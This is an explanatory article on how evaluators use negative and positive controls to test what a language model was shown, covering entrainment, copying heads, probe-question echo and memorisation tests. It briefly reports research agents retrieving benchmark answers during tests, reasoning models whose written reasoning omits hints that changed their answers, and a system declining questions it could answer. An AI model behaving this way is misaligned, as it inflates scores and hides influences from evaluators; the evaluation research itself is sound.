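# Negative and positive controls in tests of what a language model has been shown

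## What it means to test what a model has been shown

Evaluators of language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, often need to know whether a particular piece of text reached a model before it answered. The text may be the answer to an exam question, a confidential record or a planted hint. A complete log of the model's input would show whether the text was there, but outsiders often can't see the log, and even a full log doesn't show whether the model used the text. In these cases evaluators use a detector, which is any procedure that uses a model's answers, output probabilities or internal state to infer what the model received. Detectors make mistakes, and the usual way to find these mistakes is to run the detector on controls, which are conditions where the evaluator already knows the right result.

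Deep research agents, which search the web over many steps before they answer, can find a test's questions and answers online while they are taking it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the pages that such agents visited during medical benchmarks. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from MedQA, a set drawn from medical exams. On a harder set, MedXpertQA, the agent Tongyi Deep Research scored 73% on the 22 questions whose answers it had retrieved, and 44% on those where its searches had found benchmark-related sites but neither the question's text nor the answer.

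### Tokens, context and activations

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. To write, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

The context is all the text a model receives for one response: the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), any documents, the results of tools such as web search, and the user's messages. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, which also includes the evaluator's question.

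The model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for that token, called an activation. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that in models that read strictly from left to right, the activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position. If a word first appears as the 500th token, the activations at the first 499 positions are the same with or without it.

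Suppose an operator gives a model the minutes of five committee meetings and asks for a summary. In some runs, one set of minutes contains the sentence "The codeword is marigold." In the other runs, the minutes are identical except that this sentence is missing. An evaluator who cannot see the minutes has to decide for each run whether the word was there. "Marigold" is the target, meaning the word, fact or passage that the model may have been shown. A probe question is any text the evaluator adds to get a report from the model, such as "Did the documents mention a codeword?" If a probe question contains the target, as in "Did you see the word marigold?", the model can copy it from the question.

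### Received, taken up, acted on

Someone who announces that "the model saw marigold" could mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

Context exposure means that the word was in the context. A log can prove this, and in principle so can the model's activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for practically all settings of a model's parameters, two different prompts never produce the same activation at the last token. Billions of comparisons on six models found no exceptions. The paper's algorithm, SIPIT, rebuilds a prompt from the activations of a single layer. Starting at the first position, it tries tokens until one reproduces the observed activation, then moves on to the next position. Run on the five documents, it would return "marigold" along with every other word, whether or not the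 model had used it, so recovering a word this way is evidence only that the model received it.

Uptake means that the model represented or used the text in some way, beyond receiving it. Models often overlook information available to them. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents whose context keeps growing, describes an agent that had to compile a schedule of final exams from course announcements and emails. It ignored the exam information in the emails and produced an incomplete schedule. To show uptake of the codeword, an evaluator needs evidence that the model represented or used its content. For example, the model might correctly answer what kind of thing the codeword is more often than it would by guessing. A difference in activations between runs with and without the word is not enough, because the result of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that there is always a difference.

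Showing that the text changed the answer requires comparing the model's answers to the same question with and without the text. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) made this comparison by adding hints to 498 multiple-choice questions given to 12 reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning did not always acknowledge the hint. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models.

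The effect of what a model has been shown is better measured by comparing its scores on the same questions with and without that material than by comparing its scores on different questions. In the MedQA data of Wang and colleagues, Tongyi Deep Research scored 69% on the 16 questions whose wording, but not answer, it had found online. It scored 88% on those for which it had found only benchmark-related sites. Finding a question's wording is very unlikely to have made the agent worse at answering it. More probably, those 16 questions were harder, or the agent searched longer when it was stuck and so was more likely to find the wording.

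### Exposure in context and exposure in training

A model can also be shown text during training, when a developer adjusts its parameters so that it predicts very large amounts of text. A document in the training data leaves only a slight change spread across the parameters, whereas text in the context is present verbatim for one response. An evaluator can delete a document from the context and run the model again to see how it behaves without it, but must train the model again to see how it behaves without a document in its training data.

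In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip, and compared the result with the institute's own run, which used otherwise identical data. For documents new to the model, a single exposure made the text about 2% more probable per token on average. A detector based on the difference between the two runs caught 3.8% of the inserted documents at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Finer calibration raised the share caught to as much as 31.4%. Scientific papers that had not been inserted also became more probable, because the model had trained on similar ones. That increase was nearly twice as large as the additional increase from inserting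 a scientific paper. A rise in probability alone therefore could not show that a particular paper had been in the data.

A codeword in the context is usually easier to find. But a model may produce "marigold" even with no document in its context, because the word appeared many times in its training data as an ordinary English word.

### Four families of detector

The easiest detector is to ask the model, which requires only a chat window. But the reply is just more text generated from the same context, which now includes the probe question. Someone also has to decide which replies count as a yes. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave acknowledgement rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

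An evaluator can plant a distinctive string, a "canary", in the material a model is shown and search the output for it, instead of asking the model what it saw. *ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used this design to audit methods meant to keep private examples in a prompt from leaking. In each run, the canary was added to the examples with a probability of one half, and an auditor who did not know whether it had been added inferred this from the output. Random strings of characters work well because a model is very unlikely to write one by chance. An ordinary word such as "marigold" is a worse canary, particularly if the material involves a garden. Canaries can also help trace published tests. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for discrimination by AI agents, was released with a canary and a measured false-positive rate. Once a canary is public,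 though, its appearance in the output does not show whether the model saw it in training or in its context.

Some interfaces expose the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, which allows a finer measurement. Suppose that after the words "The codeword is" the model gives "marigold" a probability of 0.0001 without the documents and 0.02 with them. The documents have made the word 200 times as probable, even if it never appears in the output. Whether this increase reveals the codeword depends on what else in the documents could have caused it. Minutes that discuss flower beds at length would raise the probability of every flower name, much as related papers raised the uninserted ones in OLMo 2.

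Reading activations requires access to the model's internals. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced one tool for this, the Activation Oracle, which is a language model that takes in another model's activations and a question about them and answers in words. An evaluator could give it activations from the summary run and ask whether the model is holding a codeword. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) warns that such tools are hard to evaluate because of text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs nearby text from the activations and answers from that text.

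### Hits, misses and false alarms

Each run ends in one of four ways, whatever the detector. Suppose the evaluator runs the codeword test 40 times, 20 with the codeword sentence and 20 without.

| | Detector reports "marigold" | Detector reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| "Marigold" in the context (20 runs) | 16 hits | 4 misses |
| "Marigold" absent (20 runs) | 3 false alarms | 17 correct rejections |

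The hit rate is the share of runs with the target in which the detector reports it, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the target in which the detector reports it, here 3 of 20, or 15%. Neither rate means much without the other, because a detector that reports "marigold" every time has a hit rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%. When half the runs contain the target, its overall accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing.

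This way of counting comes from signal detection theory, the study of how well an observer tells a signal from noise. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, also takes its catch trials from that tradition. In a catch trial, the experimenter does nothing and the correct report is "nothing".

Hit rates and false-alarm rates can both vary a great deal between models. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested models that accept pictures as well as text. They added the numerical pattern for a concept, such as "dog", to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Gemma-3-27B reported one in 44.7% of 150 such trials and in only 3 of 972 trials with nothing injected. It missed more than half of the injections, but its reports were good evidence of an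 injection. InternVL3.5-8B answered yes in 150 of 151 trials with nothing injected. In those trials it was shown a picture of an object, and it often named an association as the thought, such as "ripe" for an apple. When it was shown a blank grey picture and a concept was injected, it said yes 8.7% of the time. A hit rate from one setting can't be compared with a false-alarm rate from another, so runs with and without the target need to match in everything else.

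### Where controls come from

Laboratory scientists have long used controls to check their instruments. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, describe a search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a protective coating. The negative control is a set of wells on the test plate that get no compound, where biofilm should grow freely. The positive control is a set of wells that get an antibiotic that blocks biofilm completely. If biofilm doesn't grow in the untreated wells, or grows despite the antibiotic, the results for the new compounds may be unreliable. Hunter and colleagues note that some researchers also use "negative control" for a group that gets the standard treatment. In tests of what a model has been shown, a negative control is a condition in which a working detector should detect nothing.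 A positive control is a condition in which the target was certainly present, so a working detector must detect it.

A failed negative control can stop a bad test before it does harm. In early February 2020, public health laboratories received the first coronavirus test kits from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and checked them before using them on patients. According to *Summary of the Findings* (2020), a review of the episode, a negative control gave a positive result, so the laboratories did not use the kits and no patient got a wrong result from them. The CDC's internal investigation, *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) real-time RT-PCR diagnostic panel*, found that stray synthetic template had contaminated one component of the test. In another component, two of the ingredients bound to each other and generated a signal with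 no virus present. Similarly, a probe question that contains "marigold" can generate the report by itself.

A positive control helps explain a negative result. *Detection of the amoeba Entamoeba gingivalis in periodontal pockets* describes samples in which a DNA test found nothing. The amoeba's DNA might have been absent or degraded, or something in the sample might have blocked the test. To check for interference, the researchers added a small, known amount of the amoeba's DNA. If the test still found nothing, or showed only a faint band, they concluded that the sample was interfering and stopped counting it as negative.

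*Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) popularised the term "negative control" in epidemiology for observational studies, where researchers cannot assign exposures and a hidden factor may produce a misleading association. For example, a study of air pollution and mortality can look at deaths on the day before the pollution. The pollution cannot have caused those deaths, so any association points to bias. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) restates the earlier paper's two conditions. The control must have no causal link to the exposure or outcome being studied, and it must share the sources of bias that could distort the main result. The second condition is easy to neglect. If an evaluator removes the five documents and also drops the probe question, the control will show no effect, however badly worded the question was.

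In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) cite Lipsitch and colleagues as the source for the negative controls they use in audits of AI benchmarks. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) applies such a control to a popular test for training exposure, which gives a model the first part of a maths problem and checks whether it completes the rest word for word. Problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, are newer than every model in the study, so a sound test should flag none of them. With 80% of each problem supplied, the test flagged 6.2%. With 40% to 60% supplied, exact matching produced no false alarms, which suggests that short endings are sometimes guessable.

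In the codeword test, negative controls check for false alarms. An empty-context control removes the documents and keeps everything else, including the probe question, so it catches reports that arise from the question's wording or the model's habits. It cannot catch a detector that repeats whatever the documents contain, because there are no documents to repeat. Catching such a detector requires a distractor, a word matched to the target that the detector should not report. If the minutes also mention lavender in passing, and the detector names "lavender" as the codeword as often as "marigold", it is repeating words from the documents without identifying the codeword. A positive control checks for misses. The evaluator puts "marigold" into the documents and checks that the detector reports it, because a detector that never reports anything would pass all the negative controls.

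## How a detector comes to repeat the prompt

Language models tend to repeat words from their prompts, so a detector built on a model's answers or probabilities tends to do the same. It may name "marigold" because the minutes gave the word as a codeword, because they mentioned marigolds in passing, or because the evaluator's question mentioned them.

### Contextual entrainment

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that almost any word, even a random one, becomes more probable as a model's next word once it has appeared in the context. They call this contextual entrainment. In their opening example, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, completes the sentence "Greece is located on the continent of" correctly and with confidence when nothing precedes it. If "Japan is in Asia." comes first, "Asia" becomes more probable, although the added sentence is true and gives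 no information about Greece. The word "Asia" alone has the same effect, so the effect doesn't depend on the model misapplying a statement.

The measure is simple. Before it computes probabilities, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It then exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. Adding 1 to one token's logit therefore multiplies its odds by about 2.7 if the other logits stay put. Entrainment of a token t is the change in its logit when the context is added to an otherwise identical prompt:

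Δ(t) = (logit of t with the context) − (logit of t without the context)

Niu and colleagues took facts of 15 kinds, such as capital cities and the colours of fruit, and turned them into questions like "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are". In front of each question they put one of four contexts:

- a related fact ("On the inside, bananas are white")
- an irrelevant fact ("The capital of Canada is Ottawa")
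- a single random word ("Promotion")
- a counterfactual, which is a false version of the related fact ("On the inside, bananas are green")

They then measured the logit of the context's key word (here "white", "Ottawa", "Promotion" or "green") in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On average, the word became more probable in every model and with every kind of context. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1-8B with the first three kinds of context.

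| Context | Logit of the context word, without → with | Probability of the context word | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related fact | 8.94 → 13.02 | 0.48% → 3% | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant fact | 3.05 → 7.96 | 0.008% → 0.25% | 38% → 35% |
| Random word | 3.19 → 7.19 | 0.034% → 0.35% | 38% → 34% |

The random word became about ten times as probable, but the right answer was still nearly a hundred times more probable than the random word. A detector that searches the output would therefore rarely find the random word, although comparing probabilities would show a clear rise. These questions have well-known answers that compete with the copied word, but "What was the codeword?" does not, so a modest increase in the copied word's probability might be enough to make the model write it.

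False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. After "The capital city of Germany is Moscow", Llama-3.1-8B still gave the capital of Nigeria correctly, but "Berlin" and "Moscow" were its second and fourth most probable answers, even though "Berlin" was not in the prompt. In questions about which language people speak in a country, adding an irrelevant fact raised the average probability of the right answer from 23% to 56%, although the fact did not contain that answer. Without context, the model may complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football", and putting a factual sentence first makes a factual completion more likely. So a rise in a word's probability does not by itself show that the word was in the context.

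A stricter comparison uses two sets of minutes that differ only in whether they contain the word "marigold". If "marigold" is more probable with the minutes that contain it, the word's presence caused the rise. That is good evidence of context exposure but poor evidence that the model adopted "marigold" as the codeword, because "lavender", which is mentioned once in passing, would probably become more probable too.

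### How attention heads copy a word

Most of this copying runs through attention heads, the components of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. At the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts what comes next, a head works roughly as follows:

1. It gives each token so far a weight, and the weights add up to 1.
2. It passes each token's activation through a fixed transformation and adds up the results in proportion to the weights.
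3. It adds this sum to the activation at the last token.
4. After the final layer, the model compares the last token's activation with a stored direction for every token in the vocabulary. The better the match, the higher that token's logit.

In a copying head, the transformed activation of "marigold" points partly along the stored direction for "marigold", so any weight the head gives the word raises that word's logit. The head may give more weight to words that suit the question, but a word that doesn't suit it can still receive some. The copied word also becomes part of the last token's activation, where a tool that reads activations can find it without text inversion.

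The best-known copying heads are induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, an induction head makes B more probable after another A. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which adds information about the preceding token to each token's representation. The induction head uses this information to find the token that came after the earlier A, and copies it. If the minutes contain "The codeword is marigold" and the probe question ends with "The codeword is", an induction head can supply "marigold" by matching the phrase.

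Entrainment doesn't need a repeated phrase. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, measured how much copying remains without one. They took prompts of the form A B … A and replaced the first A with a different token, leaving B in place. In five models, the ten copying heads they had selected kept between 7% and 26% of their direct contribution to B's logit. Heads chosen for induction kept at most 4%. Most of the copying heads' effect therefore depended on the repeated cue, but the same head can copy with or without it. Some of the heads also copied several words of a sentence at once, so a single passage can raise many of a detector's candidate words together.

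When a head gives weight to a word and the word's logit rises, the match could still be a coincidence. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) ran a more direct test in *Copying Before Suppression*, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Early in training, the Pythia models (a family of open research models) go through a stage where they favour "John". At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name on only 31.7% of prompts. Dahiya and Blondin identified heads that contributed to this error and replaced only the information these heads took from the first "John" with what they would have taken from the other name. The heads' contribution moved towards the substituted name in all four models tested.

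The mechanism that restrains this copying developed later in training. In the finished 160-million-parameter model, one attention head does the most to suppress the repeated name, but at the low point it gave that name less than 1% of its attention. Dahiya and Blondin transplanted this head's final parameters into the early version of the model, and did the same with its counterpart in two larger models. This change alone recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training produced.

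Niu and colleagues instead searched for heads to switch off. For questions about capital cities, their method picked out 36 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Without context, the distracting word ranked, on average, about 1,757th among the model's candidates for the next word. A context containing the word raised it to rank 38, and switching off the 36 heads lowered it to about 1,290. The method found different heads for different kinds of fact. Even for capital cities, each of five repeat searches returned between 60 and 96 heads, and any two of these sets shared only about a third to a half of their combined members. Copying is probably spread over many partly interchangeable heads rather than confined to a fixed few.

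### Larger models and whole sentences

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured entrainment in seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that whether smaller models copy more depends on the context. They fitted a power law, Δ = a·N^b, where N is the number of parameters, so a positive b means that entrainment grows with size.

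| Context | Δ at 111 million | Δ at 13 billion | Exponent b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.33 |
| Random word | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.22 |

Each doubling in model size reduced the influence of false statements by about 20% and increased the copying of random words by about 16%. The influence of related facts also fell with size (b = −0.13), while the copying of irrelevant facts rose (b = +0.09). All four effects had the same direction in the Pythia models.

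Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at reproducing patterns from the context and at discounting statements that clash with what they know. A random word contains no claim for a model to discount, so only the first improvement shows. They did not look inside the models to check this. Their counterfactuals also differ from those of Niu and colleagues in a way that affects the numbers. "The capital of Germany is Munich" comes directly before "The capital of Germany is", and the repeated phrase triggers induction heads, so part of the very high figure for the smallest model may come from ordinary pattern completion.

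Both families date from 2023 and include no model larger than 13 billion parameters, so the fitted curves are a weak guide to the size of the effect in a current frontier model. However, the larger models copied more in the random-word condition, which resembles a test that uses a canary made of random characters or a codeword unrelated to the meeting.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the measure to whole sentences. They placed a sentence in the context and calculated how much this changed the log-probability of the model giving the same sentence as its answer, averaged over the sentence's tokens. Across 26 models, sentences from the context became more probable. For statements of opinion, the average gain in the Qwen3 family fell from 3.91 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 3.35 in the 32-billion-parameter one. This means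 the typical token became about 50 times as probable in the smaller model and about 28 times as probable in the larger.

The exception was false factual sentences, whose gain rose slightly with model size. This doesn't necessarily contradict the April result from Kukreja and colleagues, because the two measures differ. The earlier one scores a single word directly after the question, while the later one scores each word given the preceding words of the sentence, so after the first few words the sentence itself provides a cue for induction. Larger models may also consider a false sentence less likely to begin with, which leaves more room for its probability to rise.

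Liu and Chu also found that opinion statements that were neither in the prompt nor an answer to the question became more probable, which is awkward for someone building a detector. This gain grew with model size, from roughly 0.4–0.6 in the smallest models to 0.8–1.0 in the largest. A sentence the model was shown still stood out clearly, but its margin over a sentence merely on a similar topic was narrower in large models than in small ones.

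Training models to follow instructions left the boost in probability almost unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 2.11 before this training and 2.14 after. The effect on answers shrank much more. When a false statement preceded the question, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 22.4% before the training and from 79.2% to 55.3% after it. A detector based on probabilities can therefore give a different result from one based on answers for the same model, because it picks up copying that seldom appears in the text.

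### Words supplied by the probe question

The probe question is also part of the context and usually comes right before the answer, so a model can copy from it in the same way.

Wigler and Tsfasman (2026), in *Reach Into The CHOIR*, show how much of an answer can come from the question. They asked an ensemble of language models for ranked lists of up to 25 answers. One question, about processes in the models that might resemble inner experience, came in two versions. The cued version named seven human states, including noticing, effort and surprise, and asked what in the model's processing played a similar role. The open version asked for such processes without naming any. Another model turned each list entry into a short concept, and Wigler and Tsfasman compared these concepts with the question's vocabulary using embeddings, lists of numbers that place words and phrases with similar meanings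 close together. The echo rate, the share of concepts within a fixed small distance of some term in the question, was 78.3% for the cued version and 4.4% for the open one.

This measures closeness in meaning, so the 78.3% includes paraphrases and near-synonyms as well as exact repetition. Some of the overlap also came from following instructions, because the cued question directly asked what functions like noticing and what functions like effort (though it also asked the model to avoid psychological vocabulary). The cued version is also longer, so it contains more terms that a concept could be close to. The contrast is good evidence that a question's wording can supply the content of the answers, but weaker evidence about how much of that is mechanical copying.

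The same experiment shows that agreement between models is no safeguard against echo. The models' ranked lists agreed 1.10 times as much as shuffled lists would have with the cued question, and 2.27 times as much with the open question. Wigler and Tsfasman also rewrote six everyday prompts to remove cue words. Echo fell in all six, while agreement fell in three and rose in three. If several models all answer "marigold" to a leading question, their agreement may come from the question itself.

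Cue words can also enter through instructions and examples. *Scaling In, Not Up?* (2026) tested GPT-5 on interpreting citations and found that when paragraphs nudged the model towards one reading, its hypotheses were more likely to use words from those paragraphs. The paper describes this as a shift in the probability of certain words, not as proof of direct copying.

The wording of an instruction can be enough to make a model repeat its prompt. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested whether an irrelevant concept in a prompt, such as koalas, affects what a model writes next, as measured by the similarity between the concept and the response. When given the instruction "Complete the sentence:", Gemini 2.5 Flash replied conversationally in roughly a third of cases, for example by restating the prompt or commenting on the animal. These replies would have raised the similarity score even without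 the influence being tested. The researchers therefore gave Gemini a stricter instruction that asked for only the missing words, and they used the same wording in the runs with the concept and in the control runs.

In the extreme case, the model repeats the question instead of answering it. Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues studied this in small models trained to follow instructions (*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, 2026). They counted an output as an echo only if it began with at least 40% of the prompt's tokens. Their highest rate was 15.4%, for a compressed version of the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 on prompts built by repeatedly feeding models their own answers. Such prompts are unusual, so these rates are weak evidence about everyday use.

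Okulska and colleagues traced prompt echoing in Gemma 3n, a small Google model, to its copying heads. The model echoed the prompt in 4.97% of runs. Switching off its 16 strongest copying heads eliminated the echoes, while switching off 16 random heads left the rate at 4.65%. They also took prompts that had not produced an echo in screening and forced the model's answer to start with the prompt's first five tokens. The model then continued copying in 39.9% of runs. A reply that begins by restating the probe question may give copying heads the same kind of start, and a search for the target would count the resulting copy as a hit.

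### Two sources of echo

When the model repeats "marigold", the word may have come from the minutes it was shown or from the probe question. The output looks the same either way, but the evaluator can tell the two sources apart by changing the prompt.

The empty-context control keeps the probe question but leaves out the minutes, so it can detect echo only from the question. Detecting echo from the minutes requires a distractor.

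A distractor can't replace the empty-context control either. If "marigold" is in both the minutes and the probe question, and "lavender" is only in the minutes, a detector that copies from the question will report "marigold" and omit "lavender". It will look selective even though it only repeated the evaluator's word.

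## The empty-context control: what the detector reports when nothing was shown

In the codeword test, the evaluator runs the empty-context control in five steps and counts every report of "marigold" as a false alarm:

1. Remove the five sets of minutes and anything else that could carry their contents, such as file names, earlier summaries or saved notes.
2. Keep the system prompt, the template around the documents and the probe question, word for word.
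3. Keep the same model version and sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token.
4. Score the replies in the same way, including any rule for choosing which replies count.
5. Run as many trials as in the test with the minutes.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on how generative AI produces false positives in science, warns that a control underestimates false positives if it only switches off the generator and skips the rest of the analysis. Suppose the evaluator asks the probe question in five wordings and records a hit if any reply contains "marigold". If each reply has a 5% chance of containing the word when the model hasn't been shown the minutes, and the replies are independent, the whole procedure has a false-alarm rate of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, but a control that scored single replies would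 put it at 5%.

The control may also have fewer distinct trials than it appears to. Twenty sets of minutes make 20 different prompts, but removing the minutes may leave 20 copies of the same prompt, and the runs then differ only through random sampling. Varying the wording of the probe question in both conditions helps. Even then, 20 runs without a false alarm can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 10%.

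### Keeping the probe question unchanged

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran a large empty-context control on models that accept pictures as well as text. They asked 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching a picture. The models, which included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing picture more than 60% of the time on average. When Asadi and colleagues left the pictures out of six established benchmarks, four models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. On MicroVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 44% correctly without the images and 61.5% with them.

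Other researchers have run this kind of control by telling the model that the picture is missing and asking it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, its accuracy on all three benchmarks they tried was lower than when they removed the pictures but left the question unchanged. Accuracy on the altered question was therefore an underestimate of how well the model could do on the original question without pictures.

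The system in *From Crawled to Published* (2025) was told to answer questions from retrieved documents and not from its own knowledge. When the researchers removed the documents but kept the template the same, it never gave a confident correct answer on any benchmark. When they pushed it to guess, it correctly answered most of the questions that the full system had got right on one benchmark, KILT, so it had been declining to answer questions that it could have answered.

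A clean result of this kind can mislead, because once the context contains documents, the model may stop declining and answer from its own knowledge. The evaluator will then attribute the answer to the documents. Both versions are worth running, because the unchanged question measures the false-alarm rate and a forced guess helps to show what the model could have answered without the documents.

### Habitual guesses

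If the probe question contains "marigold" and the detector reports the word with no minutes present, the report is probably an echo of the question. The evaluator can check by removing the word from the question. If the detector still reports it, the model may tend to guess that word.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) told two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, that a researcher would inject a "thought" about a word on half of the trials. They then asked each model whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about. They used the same injection method as Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, with words from a list of 821. When nothing was injected, Qwen reported a thought in 0 of 30 trials and Llama in 0 of 50.

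With injections, the models often reported a thought but named the wrong word. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. "Apple" was not one of the 821 words. If it had been the only target, Qwen's frequent "apple" guesses would have looked like correct identifications. The scoring instructions also accepted closely related words, so "apple" would count as correct when the injected word was "fruit", which was one of the 821. This could have affected only a few of those words, but it could decide the result of a test with a single target.

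The untouched trials did not expose the habit, because both models answered "no" and so never had to name a word. Lederman and Mahowald also asked Qwen simple questions without any injection. It gave "apple" a probability of 97% as the answer to "Name a word", but only 2.4% for "Pick a random word". Llama gave "apple" 0.01% for "Name a word". Forcing a guess with "Name a word" would therefore have revealed Qwen's habit but not Llama's, and "Pick a random word" would have mostly hidden Qwen's.

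A safer test makes a habitual word unlikely to be the right answer. The evaluator can draw a new codeword at random for each run. *Latent Introspection* (2026), another study of injected concepts, had the model answer with the digit of an entry in a freshly shuffled list, so that a tendency to produce certain words would not yield the right digit. For the codeword test, the probe question could list "marigold" among ten flower names. In the empty-context runs, the model should pick "marigold" about one time in ten. A higher share would mean that it favours the word even without the minutes. Copying from the question gives "marigold" no special advantage, because the nine alternatives appear there too.

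### Answers from the model's own knowledge

When the target is a fact rather than an arbitrary word, the model may already know it. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) points out that accuracy with the documents present can't show whether a correct answer came from them or from what the model already knew. *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, reports an average accuracy of 73% with the document and 31% without it. Without the document, the model could answer a question about 2030 as a target date for malaria goals, which is widely known, but when asked how many obstacles a document named, it said "many" when the document gave two.

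These two rates show how much a correct answer reveals. If half of the runs include the document, the chance that a correct answer came from a run with the document is

0.73 / (0.73 + 0.31) ≈ 70%

A correct answer can be better evidence of what a model was shown when the model knows less to begin with. In *OKBench* (2025), which generates fresh questions automatically, Llama-3.3-70B scored 90.1% with the passage containing the answer and 16.1% without it. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.9% and 2.7%. If runs with and without the passage are equally common, a correct answer comes from a run with the passage 85% of the time for the larger model and 97% of the time for the smaller one. The effect of context also depends on the questions. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), seeing the picture raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points across ten subject areas.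 An empty-context rate from one set of questions is therefore a poor substitute for measuring it on another.

The control is better at estimating how often models answer correctly without the material than at judging individual questions. Asadi and colleagues used it to filter MicroVQA, discarding every question that any of three models answered correctly without the image, and kept only 240 of 1,042 questions. But each question has five options, so if three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be correct on about 49% of the questions. The filter would therefore discard nearly half of the benchmark even if every question required the image.

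### Negative controls in studies of training data

Researchers who test whether a model can complete passages from its training data also need a negative control, but they can't empty the training data. Instead, they run the same procedure on text the model could not have seen, such as a book published after its training.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. Given a 50-token opening, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, which is the false-alarm rate. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so longer matches were rarer but much better evidence that a passage was in the training data.

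To judge a single passage, Cooper and colleagues score how readily the model generates it, then compare that score with the scores of N control passages:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If none of 99 controls reaches the passage's score, p is 1/100. A passage from outside the training data would outscore all the controls at most 1% of the time, provided it resembles them in source, format, length and anything else that affects the score. The controls must also be truly unseen. One of the new books used as a control, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which is much older than the model, so Cooper and colleagues removed such quotations before setting their threshold. The equivalent mistake in the codeword test would be to delete the minutes but leave a summary of them in the system prompt.

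The probe needs checking too, a criticism Cooper (2026) makes of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* trained models further on some books and then tested how much of other books they had memorised. For each excerpt, GPT-4o wrote a detailed plot summary about half the excerpt's length, and the model under test expanded the summary into prose 100 times. The researchers counted any run of five or more consecutive words that also appeared in the book. On this measure, models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book.

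Cooper illustrates the problem with an invented passage. The book's text is "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and the summary mentions a hobbit named Frodo and his companion Sam, who decide to go down to the marsh. A capable model could write the book's exact words by expanding the summary, without having seen the book. The study discarded five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but this would not remove the match because the names and "to the marsh" are too scattered in the summary.

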